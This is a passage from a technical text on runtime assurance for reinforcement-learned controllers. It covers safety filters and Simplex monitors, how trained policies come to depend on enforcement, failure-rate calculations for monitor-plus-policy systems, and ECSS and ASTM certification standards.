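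A penalty also changes what training optimises. In principle it needn't change the best behaviour, because a policy that proposes the corrected command itself earns the same reward and incurs no penalty. But most policies add random variation to their commands during training. Near the boundary, some of those commands will incur the penalty, so the policy learns to keep a little further away than it has to.

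### 880 trained policies

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest early evidence on these choices. An *ablation study* changes or removes one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a simulated spacecraft in two and three dimensions. They used PPO and SAC, and four kinds of enforcement: Simplex switching and barrier filters, each in an explicit and an implicit form.

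Hamilton and colleagues trained some policies without enforcement, with or without a penalty for breaking a limit. They trained others with enforcement and recorded either the proposed command, the proposed command with a penalty, or the executed command. They then ran each finished policy 100 times with enforcement on and 100 times with it off. If performance drops sharply when enforcement is off, the policy has become *dependent* on it.

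The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit was about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and fell as the spacecraft approached. With PPO and implicit Simplex, policies trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 92% of two-dimensional runs with enforcement on and 34% with it off. Policies trained with the penalty docked in 73% with enforcement on and 46% with it off. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty docked in 89% of runs with enforcement on and 92% with it off. Enforcement intervened only once in those 1,000 runs, so the small difference must come from something else, such as the random starting positions.

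The full two-dimensional results for PPO show why success alone is a poor test of dependence.

| Enforcement during training | Penalty | Success, on | Success, off | Steps in violation per run, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | no | 0.85 | 0.83 | 155 |
| Explicit Simplex | yes | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| Implicit Simplex | no | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| Implicit Simplex | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
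| Explicit barrier filter | no | 0.96 | 0.23 | 127 |
| Explicit barrier filter | yes | 0.93 | 0.80 | 153 |
| Implicit barrier filter | no | 0.96 | 0.19 | 115 |
| Implicit barrier filter | yes | 0.95 | 0.77 | 156 |

Without enforcement, the policies in the first row docked about as often as with it, but they broke a limit in 155 of the 230 steps of an average run. Only the policies in the second row had learned to respect the limits by themselves. The penalty may have been too small to have this effect more widely. It was 0.001 per intervention, against 1 point for docking, so a run with 200 corrections lost only 0.2 points. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

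When the executed command was recorded, PPO policies docked in at most 3% of runs, whatever the enforcement method. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration near the boundary, and the mismatch between chosen and recorded commands probably contributed. For SAC on the pendulum, recording the executed command worked as well as any other method. SAC rarely learned to dock in any configuration, perhaps because the reward had been designed for PPO, so the study doesn't show which kind of algorithm suits enforcement better.

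### Chance and the choice of filter

Some policies in the dependent groups were not dependent. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the random variation in its commands, determines whether a policy becomes dependent. Action aliasing is a likely explanation. Without a penalty, all proposals beyond the boundary receive the same reward, so training does not favor small excesses over large ones, and the final policy depends on its starting point.

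Chance also affects the success rates, so a 20-point difference between two rows of the table could be luck. In the two-dimensional task, the four groups of policies trained with only a penalty for violations should have been equivalent, because none of them ever encountered a filter. Their success rates with enforcement off ranged from 68% to 93%. The violation counts are more reliable, since those four groups all averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 steps per run.

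Hamilton and colleagues judge explicit Simplex the best method for training because it overrides the policy only at the last moment, so the policy is trained on the results of more of its own commands. In the braking vehicle example, if the policy requests +1 m/s² at 10 m/s, the barrier filter starts altering the command at 90 m, but a Simplex monitor with one-second steps accepts it down to 71 m. Over those 19 m, only the policy trained with Simplex is trained on the results of its own command. The implicit methods were less consistent, and the study does not clearly explain why.

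The published scores suggest another explanation. With explicit Simplex on, the unpenalised policies averaged −22.5 points in two dimensions. The scoring deducted at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit, and no other deduction was large enough to produce that total. Simplex therefore seems to have let the spacecraft exceed the limit. If it did so in training too, the penalised policies may have learned from real violations that a stricter filter would have prevented.

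### Whether filtering costs performance

Many researchers assumed that a filter must limit how good a policy can become. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter doesn't. A perfect filter always returns a command that keeps the machine in the recoverable set R, and it never changes a command that would do so anyway. The core of the argument is short:

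1. Take the best policy that never leaves R. The filter changes none of its commands, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without. Training with the filter can therefore reach at least this reward.
2. Take any policy and run it through the filter. The combination never leaves R, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy.
3. The two maxima are therefore equal.

Safety during training follows from the same definition. If every episode starts in R, the machine stays in R under any sequence of policies, including the poor ones early in training. An algorithm that converges on an ordinary problem of this type also converges with the filter in place.

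The proof concerns the reward that training approaches in the long run, so training might still be slow. It also assumes that the filter is the same in service as in training and that the dynamics don't change. A more cautious filter reduces performance. The barrier filter with α = 0.5 is not perfect in this sense, because it brakes at 60 m, when the vehicle could hold its speed for another second and still be recoverable. The best policy behind such a filter is only the best of those that accept this extra caution.

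Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, with five seeds each. In one task the car drove to a goal between four pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter, like implicit Simplex, simulated a recovery before each command. With this filter, the policy had no violations in training, and its final rewards equalled or exceeded those of an unfiltered policy and of an algorithm that caps expected cost. In the circling task it also learned much faster, probably because it spent no time driving into walls.

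This filter has a guarantee because a stopped car is safe and the simulation can check that the car stops. Computing R in advance is harder because conventional methods don't scale beyond about six continuous quantities, and the car's observations contained more than 40. The other filter therefore used a neural network to estimate whether a state was recoverable. It greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. For now, a learned estimate of R can support a hard constraint only if something else checks it, such as a simulated recovery.

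### Adding a penalty to the filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of filter and penalty more cleanly in *CBF-RL*. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, using a barrier filter, a penalty, both or neither, and tested each version in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |
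| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. That makes sense if the filter prevented the collisions from which the policy would have learned to steer away.

The penalty had two parts: one grew with how far the proposed command violated the barrier condition, and the other with the size of the filter's correction. Its weight was 100, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The tasks are too different to compare this weight directly with Hamilton and colleagues' 0.001, but a weak penalty could well explain why theirs often failed to prevent dependence.

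Yang and colleagues concluded that the filter could be removed after training. They ran a humanoid robot without one, partly because noisy sensors and limited computing power make filters hard to use on it. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with 30 cm steps, on which a conventionally trained version stumbled. Training with a filter is a good way to improve a robot that can't run one, but it doesn't replace a hard constraint, since the same method failed in 73 of the 1,000 simulated layouts with the filter off.

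### When to introduce the limits

Training a policy without enforcement and adding it later separates learning the task from enforcing the constraints. This is possible only in a simulator, where a crash does no real damage. Hamilton and colleagues' results are more favourable to this approach than might be expected. For PPO policies trained with a penalty for violations, switching on a filter that was absent during training changed the docking rate by less than 3 percentage points in seven of eight comparisons.

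In the eighth, the docking rate fell from 80% to 3%. The filter caused the drop, because policies trained with it also docked in only 3% of runs. It overrode every command, so the policy's output had no effect. Engineers can catch such a filter before training by running a simple conventional controller through it and counting the corrections.

Training with enforcement is necessary when the policy learns on real hardware. It also lets the policy learn how the filter behaves and plan around it. In the two-dimensional docking task, policies trained with a barrier filter and no penalty had the highest success rate with enforcement on, 96%. Hamilton and colleagues ranked these policies low because they judged performance with enforcement off. That ranking is less relevant to a system that never turns enforcement off, although in three dimensions the unpenalised policies did worse with enforcement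 on or off.

The third option is to train with a softer limit inside the hard one, as the InnoCube team did when it penalised body rates above 10 degrees a second under a shutdown threshold of 20. For the braking vehicle, the penalty could apply whenever stopping would require more than 0.8 m/s², while the filter still uses 1 m/s². The policy would then learn to begin braking from 10 m/s at 62.5 m instead of 50 m. At 50 m it would be travelling at 8.9 m/s, about a tenth slower than without the penalty, but a small error would use up some of the buffer without triggering the monitor.

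This seems the best default for a controller that works alongside FDIR. It isn't dangerous if the soft limit is wrong or the policy exceeds it, because the hard limit doesn't depend on it. Designers can also adjust the soft limit freely to balance speed against interventions. They should still keep the filter on for at least part of the training, so that the training includes cases where the filter corrects the policy.

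### If enforcement stops working

A dependent policy is no worse than any other while the monitor works, but it can do much worse if the monitor fails. Suppose the filter suddenly starts passing every command through when the vehicle is 60 m from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. A policy that had learned the soft limit would already be braking, but the dependent policy keeps requesting +1 m/s² because the filter has always corrected it. The vehicle hits the obstacle 4.8 seconds later at 14.8 m/s, and full braking can prevent the collision only if it starts within the first half second.

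The usual protection is to let a command reach the actuators only if the monitor has approved it. If the monitor crashes, approvals stop and a watchdog switches control to the backup. The policy's dependence on the monitor then matters little, at least for this kind of failure.

The policy's independence from the monitor matters more when the monitor keeps running but approves the wrong commands, for instance because an engineer loaded limits for a lighter vehicle. An independent policy gives some protection in that case, unless the same error also affects the policy, as a faulty speed sensor would. Another drawback of frequent interventions is that each one relies on the monitor and the backup working at that moment.

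Engineers can measure how much a policy depends on enforcement by switching enforcement off at random moments in simulation and recording how often the policy breaks a limit and how long the machine remains recoverable. The shortest of those times determines how quickly FDIR has to notice a failed monitor. Because dependence varies with the seed, engineers need to test the exact network that will fly, even if they have results from another network trained with the same settings.

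### Updates and learning in service

Oh and colleagues' safety result holds for any sequence of policies, so it covers both a policy that engineers replace every month and one that keeps learning in service. The same filter works for all of them as long as the machine's dynamics and the limits don't change.

Most other test results apply to one version only. A new network may trigger the monitor more often, depend on it more or take longer to compute. Even a long record without interventions has to restart when the network changes. After a week without an intervention, the true rate could still be as high as one in 56 hours, at 95% confidence, so a policy that changes every week can't demonstrate a lower rate from its own record.

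Before an update, engineers can recover some of this evidence by feeding recorded observations to the new policy and counting how many of its commands the monitor would reject. But the old policy determined which states appear in the recording, and the new one may lead the machine into states that were not recorded. Shadow mode has the same weakness. It is therefore sensible to start the new policy with tighter limits and keep the previous weights ready for a rollback.

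With continuous learning, a policy that did not depend on the corrections at launch can come to depend on them later. If the training program records proposed commands but does not penalize those beyond the boundary, the proposals can drift further outwards, and the reward might even improve as they do. The software should therefore keep applying the penalty after launch and track both the size and the number of corrections. Exploration on a real machine also wears out valves and bearings, because it varies the commands randomly.

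A component fault breaks the assumption that the dynamics stay the same. If the filter still uses the limit for working brakes after a brake fault, the learning program collects data in states from which the vehicle can no longer stop. FDIR should pause learning as soon as it detects a possible fault, update the limits, and let learning resume only after a test has confirmed them.

The stored transitions then need sorting too. Records from before the fault describe dynamics the vehicle no longer has, and an off-policy algorithm would go on learning from them. If only the filter has changed, the vehicle still responds to −0.5 m/s² as it did before, so records of executed commands are still correct, but records of proposed commands are not, since the new filter may turn the same +1 into −1. A designer who expects to change the limits during a mission should therefore store both commands and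 the filter version with every transition.

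## The safety argument for a constrained policy

Designers put a monitor and a backup around a policy largely because they can't prove that the policy is safe by itself. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by a group of aerospace companies, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a tool that had verified collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units, but the method was computationally infeasible for networks that process images. InnoCube's network has 192 hidden units, so size may not be the main obstacle for a small attitude controller. But a proof also has to cover the machine's motion as the network keeps issuing commands. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) still consider formal verification impractical for complex spacecraft control.

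Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, state the alternative directly. Formally verifying an untrusted autopilot can cost too much, so they propose to check its behaviour while it runs. The argument that this is safe enough has five premises:

1. The list of hazards is complete.
2. The monitor detects each hazard in time.
3. The intervention works from every state in which the monitor calls it.
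4. The policy and the monitor don't fail together.
5. Engineers have verified the monitor and the intervention to the level that the hazard requires.

In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues use premise-based arguments to assess a machine-learning system that aligns aircraft with a runway. This format lets a reviewer challenge one premise at a time. A premise that sometimes fails adds to the accident rate, so engineers also need to estimate how often each one fails.

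### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose the policy issues a dangerous command 10⁻³ times an hour, or once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000. The accident rate is then

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ an hour

A "dangerous command" here means a whole episode. A controller that runs ten times a second may request the same fatal turn fifty times in five seconds, and a monitor with a wrong speed reading will probably miss all fifty.

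Testing alone can't demonstrate a rate this low. To show a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour with 95% confidence, engineers would have to run the complete system for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without an accident. Rushby's *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems* points out that a long service record isn't enough either. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years without a catastrophic failure, this would support a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, 33 times the aviation threshold of 10⁻⁹.

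Measuring the two factors separately takes much less testing. The figure for the rate of dangerous commands needs 3,000 hours without one to support it, and the figure for the miss rate needs 30,000 dangerous commands without a miss. A simulator can generate both the hours and the commands.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory" because the share of hazards a monitor misses depends on which hazards the policy causes. Suppose a monitor catches every easy hazard and half the hard ones, and further training changes the policy as follows.

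| Per 100,000 hours | Earlier policy | Improved policy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 90 | 10 |
| Hard hazards | 10 | 20 |
| Accidents without the monitor | 100 | 30 |
| Accidents with the monitor | 5 | 10 |

The improved policy is safer on its own, but the complete system has twice as many accidents as before. The monitor's miss rate has risen from 5% to 33%, although nobody changed the monitor.

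Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car. They saved a driving network at several stages of training, recorded each version's trips, and replayed the trips with a monitor that could apply the emergency brakes in the last two seconds before a crash. They found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective, and that a training step could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the network itself safer. The networks were still immature and the simulation was simple, so the study shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

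The best reply is to use a monitor whose proof holds for any command, as in Simplex. If the model is right, such a monitor has no hard hazards, and training can't change its miss rate. This works for an attitude controller, where sensors measure the relevant state. It works less well for a car, because the monitor first has to find the obstacles, so engineers have to measure the miss rate again after every update.

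Training can also raise the rate of dangerous commands. Some policies that Hamilton and colleagues trained behind a filter came to depend on it, and such a policy might issue ten dangerous commands an hour. The same monitor would then allow 10 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ accidents an hour, or about one every six weeks.

The difference is just as large if the monitor fails silently. Suppose it stops rejecting commands once in 100,000 hours and an hourly self-test reveals the failure, on average half an hour later. A policy that issues one dangerous command in 1,000 hours has a 1 in 2,000 chance of issuing one during that half hour, which adds 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents an hour. The dependent policy will almost always issue one before the test, which adds about 9 × 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. The calculation should therefore use the rate at which the policy issues dangerous commands with enforcement off.

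### Hazards missing from the list

A policy can create hazards that no hand-written controller had. For example, it could rock a satellite back and forth at its antenna's natural frequency while keeping every torque and wheel speed within its limit. With 1% damping, the antenna would eventually bend about 50 times as far as under a steady torque of the same size. Engineers routinely check conventional attitude laws for this problem, but training on a simulated rigid satellite doesn't penalize a policy for causing it.

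The monitor doesn't protect against hazards that aren't on its list, so their full rate adds to the total. If the vibration breaks an antenna once in a million hours, the total is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, however good the monitor is.

Engineers can reduce this gap by listing effects instead of causes. A limit on the strain in the antenna catches the vibration whatever produced it. Similarly, Parker Solar Probe enters safe mode on any of nine conditions without diagnosing the cause. Engineers can also search for unlisted hazards in simulation. Hobbs and colleagues tested their policy with *adaptive stress testing*, in which software steers a simulation towards conditions that make the policy fail.

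The list of failure modes should also include any that the protection itself introduces. ECSS advises engineers to check a finished safety cage for these. On InnoCube, one example is switching off a loaded wheel.

None of these methods can show that the list is complete. A sound calculation therefore includes an allowance for unlisted hazards, though its size is largely a matter of judgement.

### Late detection

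AVSI concluded that simple monitors could keep a learned system adequately safe, provided that they detect and stop out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough. This limit applies to the longest delay, since a monitor that is fast on average can still react too late in some cases.

Suppose the monitor shares a processor with the policy, and another task delays its check of one dangerous command in 10,000 by two seconds. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 20 m in that time. If the stopping margin doesn't include those 20 m, these delays cause as many accidents as the monitor's original misses did, even if the monitor's logic is perfect.

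According to AVSI, a monitor that checks each step before the next begins uses more processing power than one that runs in the background, but it detects errors sooner. It is the safer choice for a hard constraint. The monitor should have a reserved time slot on the processor. If the actuators accept only approved commands, a late check triggers the backup unnecessarily instead of letting a dangerous command through. The limits must still allow for the time needed to detect a component fault.

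### Interventions that fail when called

In Simplex, the monitor calls the backup only from states in which the backup is known to work, so the third premise seems true by construction, provided the hardware works. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives the example of an emergency stop with faulty brakes. The safety layer can issue a correct command and the vehicle may still not slow down, because the layer neither monitors nor controls the brakes. Integral's safe mode failed in much the same way when its thrusters underperformed.

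Backup hardware is especially likely to have hidden faults because the machine seldom uses it. Suppose a backup valve jams once in a million hours. If operators test it once a year, it will be jammed on about 0.44% of the occasions when the monitor calls on it. If the monitor calls on it once every 1,000 hours, these jams add 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. Weekly tests reduce that to 8.4 × 10⁻⁸, a little less than the 10⁻⁷ from missed commands.

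Even an excellent test record may not be enough. The F-16's ground-collision system completed 1,670 recoveries without a failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in 560. If the system is needed once every 1,000 hours, that rate would allow 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. The true figure may be far lower, but showing that requires analysis of the recovery as well as flights.

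### Failing together

The product 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the policy does. Suppose that 1% of the dangerous commands have a common cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a gyroscope that both of them use. The accident rate is then

10⁻³ × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 10⁻⁵ an hour

This is about 100 times the earlier result. A perfect monitor would barely improve it, because the common cause alone contributes 10⁻⁵. To reduce that to 10⁻⁷, engineers would have to show that at most one dangerous command in 10,000 shares a cause with a monitor failure. Showing this from service records would take 30,000 dangerous commands, again equivalent to 30 million hours.

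Separate hardware doesn't remove every common cause of failure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some situations are harder to handle than others, so two independently developed programs tend to fail in the same ones. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, each program independently fails in a tenth of those, and neither fails elsewhere. Each program then fails in one situation in 1,000. Both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

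Sensor processing is another weak point. Littlewood and Rushby cite an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, on 7 October 2008, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data. Airbus uses diverse software for critical flight control, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

Engineers can work through the problem part by part instead of guessing a percentage. AVSI recommends separating the sensors, interfaces, power and computing resources of the monitor and backup from those of the learned system. For category B software, which can contribute to a catastrophic failure, ECSS suggests hardware that limits the sharing of power supplies, memory and data interfaces. Engineers can then calculate the contribution of each part that is still shared. If the shared gyroscope gives a false reading once in a million hours and a comparison with the star tracker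 catches 99% of these faults, the gyroscope contributes 10⁻⁸ undetected faults per hour.

This method works for parts with known failure rates, but not for a mistake in the requirements or in a simulator that both teams used. If engineers trained the policy and computed the limits with the same wrong moment of inertia, running them on separate processors won't help. The best protection is to have different people derive the limits and to check those limits against measurements from the real machine.

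Some designs give up part of this separation for better performance. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the safety layer cooperate with the machine-learning layer, and it keeps the original design's formal safety guarantee only under an independence condition. Designers of such systems have to show that a wrong output from the learned layer can't cause the safety layer to make a wrong decision.

### Can engineers verify the monitor?

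The argument requires verifying the monitor and backup instead of the policy, which helps only if they are easier to verify. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) notes that they might not be. Its test case was a network that estimates the centreline of a runway or taxiway from camera images to steer an aircraft. A monitor that had to estimate the same line from the same images might be as hard to verify as the network.

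The usual answer is that a monitor can solve an easier problem. In AVSI's example of an image classifier in an autopilot, the monitor only has to check that the aircraft stays a safe distance from each object, not identify the object. If aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, the monitor may not need images. Collins Aerospace similarly planned to use several different monitors based on conventional algorithms.

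A simple monitor also allows a stronger calculation. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex channel A and a channel B so simple that it might contain no design faults. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B has any design fault. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The probability that A and B both fail on a random demand is at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B contains a fault. If B has no faults, it never fails. If it has a fault, at worst it fails whenever A does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether A fails on a random demand doesn't depend on whether B contains a fault.

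Littlewood's involvement in assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, prompted this work. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. If assessors gave the secondary system a 99% chance of being free of design faults, the bound would be 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per demand.

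Littlewood and Rushby extend the method to monitors. For the policy that issues one dangerous command in 1,000 hours, engineers would need 99.99% confidence that the monitor is faultless to claim a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour. That is a demanding standard, and hardware failures add to that rate.

The assessors also don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the project was well run, with p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B = 10⁻³, and a 10% chance that it was badly run, with p_A = 10⁻² and p_B = 0.1. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the average of the two products is 10⁻⁴, over eight times as much.

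### Criticality categories

European space projects usually express the required level of verification as a category rather than a probability. Under the ECSS standards, engineers first rate the worst consequence of a failure. *Catastrophic* includes loss of life, *critical* includes loss of the mission, *major* means that the mission is seriously degraded, and *minor* covers the rest. They then assign the software a category from A, the strictest, to D.

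The category also depends on whether there is a *compensating provision*, meaning hardware, other software or an operator procedure that prevents or limits the harm if the software fails.

| Worst consequence | Software with no provision | Software with a provision | Software serving as the provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B | A |
| Critical | B | C | B |
| Major | C | D | C |
| Minor | D | – | – |

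A policy that fires a spacecraft's thrusters close to a crewed station could cause a collision that kills people, so it is category A if it controls the thrusters directly. ECSS's machine-learning handbook isn't intended for category A software. If a safety cage can prevent the collision, the policy may drop to category B, but any software in the cage must be category A. A cage made entirely of hardware avoids the need for category A software.

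The table allows a drop of only one level, so a second layer of trusted logic would not lower the policy to category C. Surrounding the policy with trusted logic reduces the work of verifying it but doesn't remove that work, because category B still requires substantial verification.

The categories can't supply numbers for the failure-rate calculation either. In civil aviation, which has a similar system of levels, AVSI notes that safety assessments treat software only qualitatively. They rely on the assumption that a sufficiently rigorous development process keeps design errors from contributing to a hazard. That assumption is plausible for a short monitor with explicit requirements but much less plausible for a trained network.

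### Learned monitors

The ECSS handbook's advice on building a safety cage includes the rule "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second stochastic model can add failure modes of its own and conventional software and hardware are easier to qualify. In its advice on reducing risk, the handbook also recommends against using one trained model to compensate for another, because a common cause could make both fail.

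*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a trained monitor that receives the same inputs as the component it watches and predicts the risk that the component's output poses. ECSS warns against this kind of design. A camera image that is too dark for the component may also be too dark for the monitor. Training several networks and letting them vote has the same weakness, and AVSI doubts that designers could ensure enough independence between the networks.

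The argument against the rule is that a trained monitor can detect problems that nobody knows how to write a limit for. Hobbs and colleagues tested a watchdog called BetterNet with a network that pointed a small satellite. BetterNet is a statistical model, fitted to simulation data, that uses activity inside the network to predict whether the network will meet its requirements. In orbit, BetterNet's prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, giving almost six minutes' warning before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

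This is promising, but a conventional calculation might have done as well in this case. The satellite had to point within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun, which is impossible when the target is less than 15 degrees from the Sun. The network turned away because the Sun was approaching, and software can predict the Sun's position long in advance. A better test would be a failure that a simple formula can't predict.

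ECSS doesn't apply its own rule absolutely. In its lunar lander example, it prefers a conventional algorithm but doesn't rule out a second trained model. A sensible compromise is to let a learned monitor trigger the backup but never cancel an intervention by the conventional monitor, and to claim no reduction in the failure rate from it. If the learned monitor misses a hazard, the system is then no worse off than without it. The remaining drawback is false alarms, which can themselves be dangerous.

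### Hazards that blocking cannot remove

Collins Aerospace lists keeping the aircraft on the pavement and minimising unnecessary stops on the runway among the aims of its taxiing system. A stopped aircraft is an obstacle for the next one to land. Terrosi and colleagues mention a similar hazard on roads, where a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

Suppose the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours and one in 1,000 of these interventions causes an accident. That adds 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour, ten times as many as missed commands cause in the original calculation. If engineers make the monitor stricter, so that it misses half as many dangerous commands but intervenes needlessly twice as often, they prevent 5 × 10⁻⁸ accidents an hour and cause another 10⁻⁶. The stricter monitor could still be the right choice for a satellite that can wait safely in any orientation.

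Some functions must not stop, such as a lunar lander's engine during descent. If a monitor shuts the engine down at a height of 1,000 m, the lander hits the surface at 57 m/s or more. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish guardrails that only prevent a particular violation from *reversionary* ones, which switch to a controller that can also complete the mission. A lander needs the second type. AVSI adds that a simplified backup must be sufficient in every operating scenario engineers anticipate, which makes it more expensive to build and verify.

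Sometimes no good option exists. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after losing reliable airspeed readings, and Rushby argues that there was no truly safe way to fly without them. Pilots are told to hold pitch and thrust steady in this situation, and Rushby suggests that automation could do the same or better. He warns that such a last-resort mode must not become a "getout", an excuse for inadequate normal protection, or a "trap" that activates by accident.

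A policy can also cause harm by doing nothing. Suppose a satellite must fire its thrusters within three hours to avoid a piece of debris. A policy that sends no command violates no limit on commands, so a monitor that only blocks commands will not prevent the collision. Inaction can also let a vehicle run out of power. The safety requirements in the simulated vehicle test of *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) include avoiding energy depletion as well as collisions.

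Engineers can make inaction a detectable violation by setting a deadline, as in bounded-liveness Simplex. But then the backup has to perform the missing action. Avoiding debris requires a planned manoeuvre, and the software to plan it is much harder to verify than a rule that closes a valve. Ground controllers can limit this complexity by uploading a tested manoeuvre in advance, which the backup carries out if the policy hasn't acted by the deadline.

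### What the safety case needs as evidence

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately introduce faults to test several premises at once. They can freeze a sensor reading, delay a message or replace the policy with a program that always issues the worst command. Testing 30,000 dangerous commands would support a miss rate of one in 10,000. This takes a little over eight hours in a simulator at one trial a second, and about three weeks on real hardware at one trial a minute.

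The result applies only to the faults that engineers injected, in the proportions they chose. Engineers should therefore test the situations that the actual policy creates and combinations of faults like the one on Integral.

The safety argument requires an upper bound on how long the monitor takes to run on the flight processor while every other task is running. Measured times are useful but may not include the worst case.

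A proof of the monitor should show that its code accepts a command only if the next state is recoverable. The proof can cover every possible command, which no test can. It can't show that engineers chose the right limit, so somebody still has to compare the limit and the model with the real machine.

Hobbs and colleagues organise tests in stages of increasing realism. Their network chose where a satellite should point, and a conventional controller set the wheel torques. They began with thousands of runs on a textbook model of the motion and continued on a more detailed simulator. In ten tests, they ran the network on a flight processor connected to the simulator, so that each command affected what the network observed next. In eight more, they added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. They then tested the network in orbit.

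The processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated the pointing commands. They also showed that the network issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. A test with recorded data would probably have missed the second problem, because recorded measurements don't change in response to commands.

The ground tests agreed closely with the flight, usually differing by less than 5 degrees in orientation. The team made these comparisons after the flight, using the actual starting conditions. The comparisons are good evidence that the simulators were realistic, but they weren't predictions.

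There is much less evidence for the protective logic. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet injected faults in the hardware tests, and they left the performance of their guardrails to a later paper. There are also few hardware tests for a claim about reliability. Even 18 tests without a failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of one in six or seven.

Tests should also measure the drawbacks of the protection. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026) assesses a monitored flight controller by its compliance with safety limits, its mission success rate and the extra computing load, in both normal and disturbed conditions. A monitor that scores well only on compliance may be preventing accidents by stopping the aircraft from completing its mission.

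Once the machine is in service, ECSS recommends logging the inputs and outputs of both the learned component and the cage whenever the cage rejects an output, including data from just before the rejection if possible. These logs can disprove an assumption fairly quickly. For example, if the safety case assumes one dangerous command in 1,000 hours but the monitor correctly rejects five in the first 1,000 hours, the assumption is almost certainly wrong. If it were true, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%.

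A log of rejections doesn't include the dangerous commands that the monitor accepted. Engineers can find these only by checking the machine's later states against the limits, preferably with measurements from a sensor that the monitor doesn't use.

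## Standards and certification

Engineers with a sound safety argument still have to persuade a customer or a certification authority to accept it. The documents they can cite differ in force. A law binds everyone it covers, a technical standard binds a company only when a contract or a regulator requires it, and a handbook or concept paper is advice. Of the main documents relevant to learned controllers, only the EU's AI Act is law, and it applies to aircraft and cars indirectly.

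### Space

Space agencies make ECSS standards binding by writing them into contracts. The ECSS machine-learning handbook of November 2024 contains guidelines rather than requirements. It covers supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where it learns structure from unlabelled data, but not reinforcement learning.

The LeLaR team applied the handbook's safety cage to a reinforcement-learned controller anyway. This seems reasonable because clipping a torque command works the same way however the network was trained. The handbook offers much less support for the training itself, because its advice on selecting and validating data is harder to transfer. A reinforcement-learned policy gets its data from a simulator, so engineers have to show that the simulator resembles the real machine.

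### A standard for the wrapper itself

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269 in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and revised it in 2021 to cover aircraft more generally. It is a standard for runtime assurance and applies to any "complex function" that designers can't assure by the usual methods. A learned policy is one example. The arrangement has four elements around the complex function:

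- an input manager, which checks the data that the protective functions use
- a safety monitor, which decides whether behaviour is still within its limits
- one or more recovery functions, which bring the aircraft back to safety
- a switch, which gives control to a recovery function when the monitor calls for it

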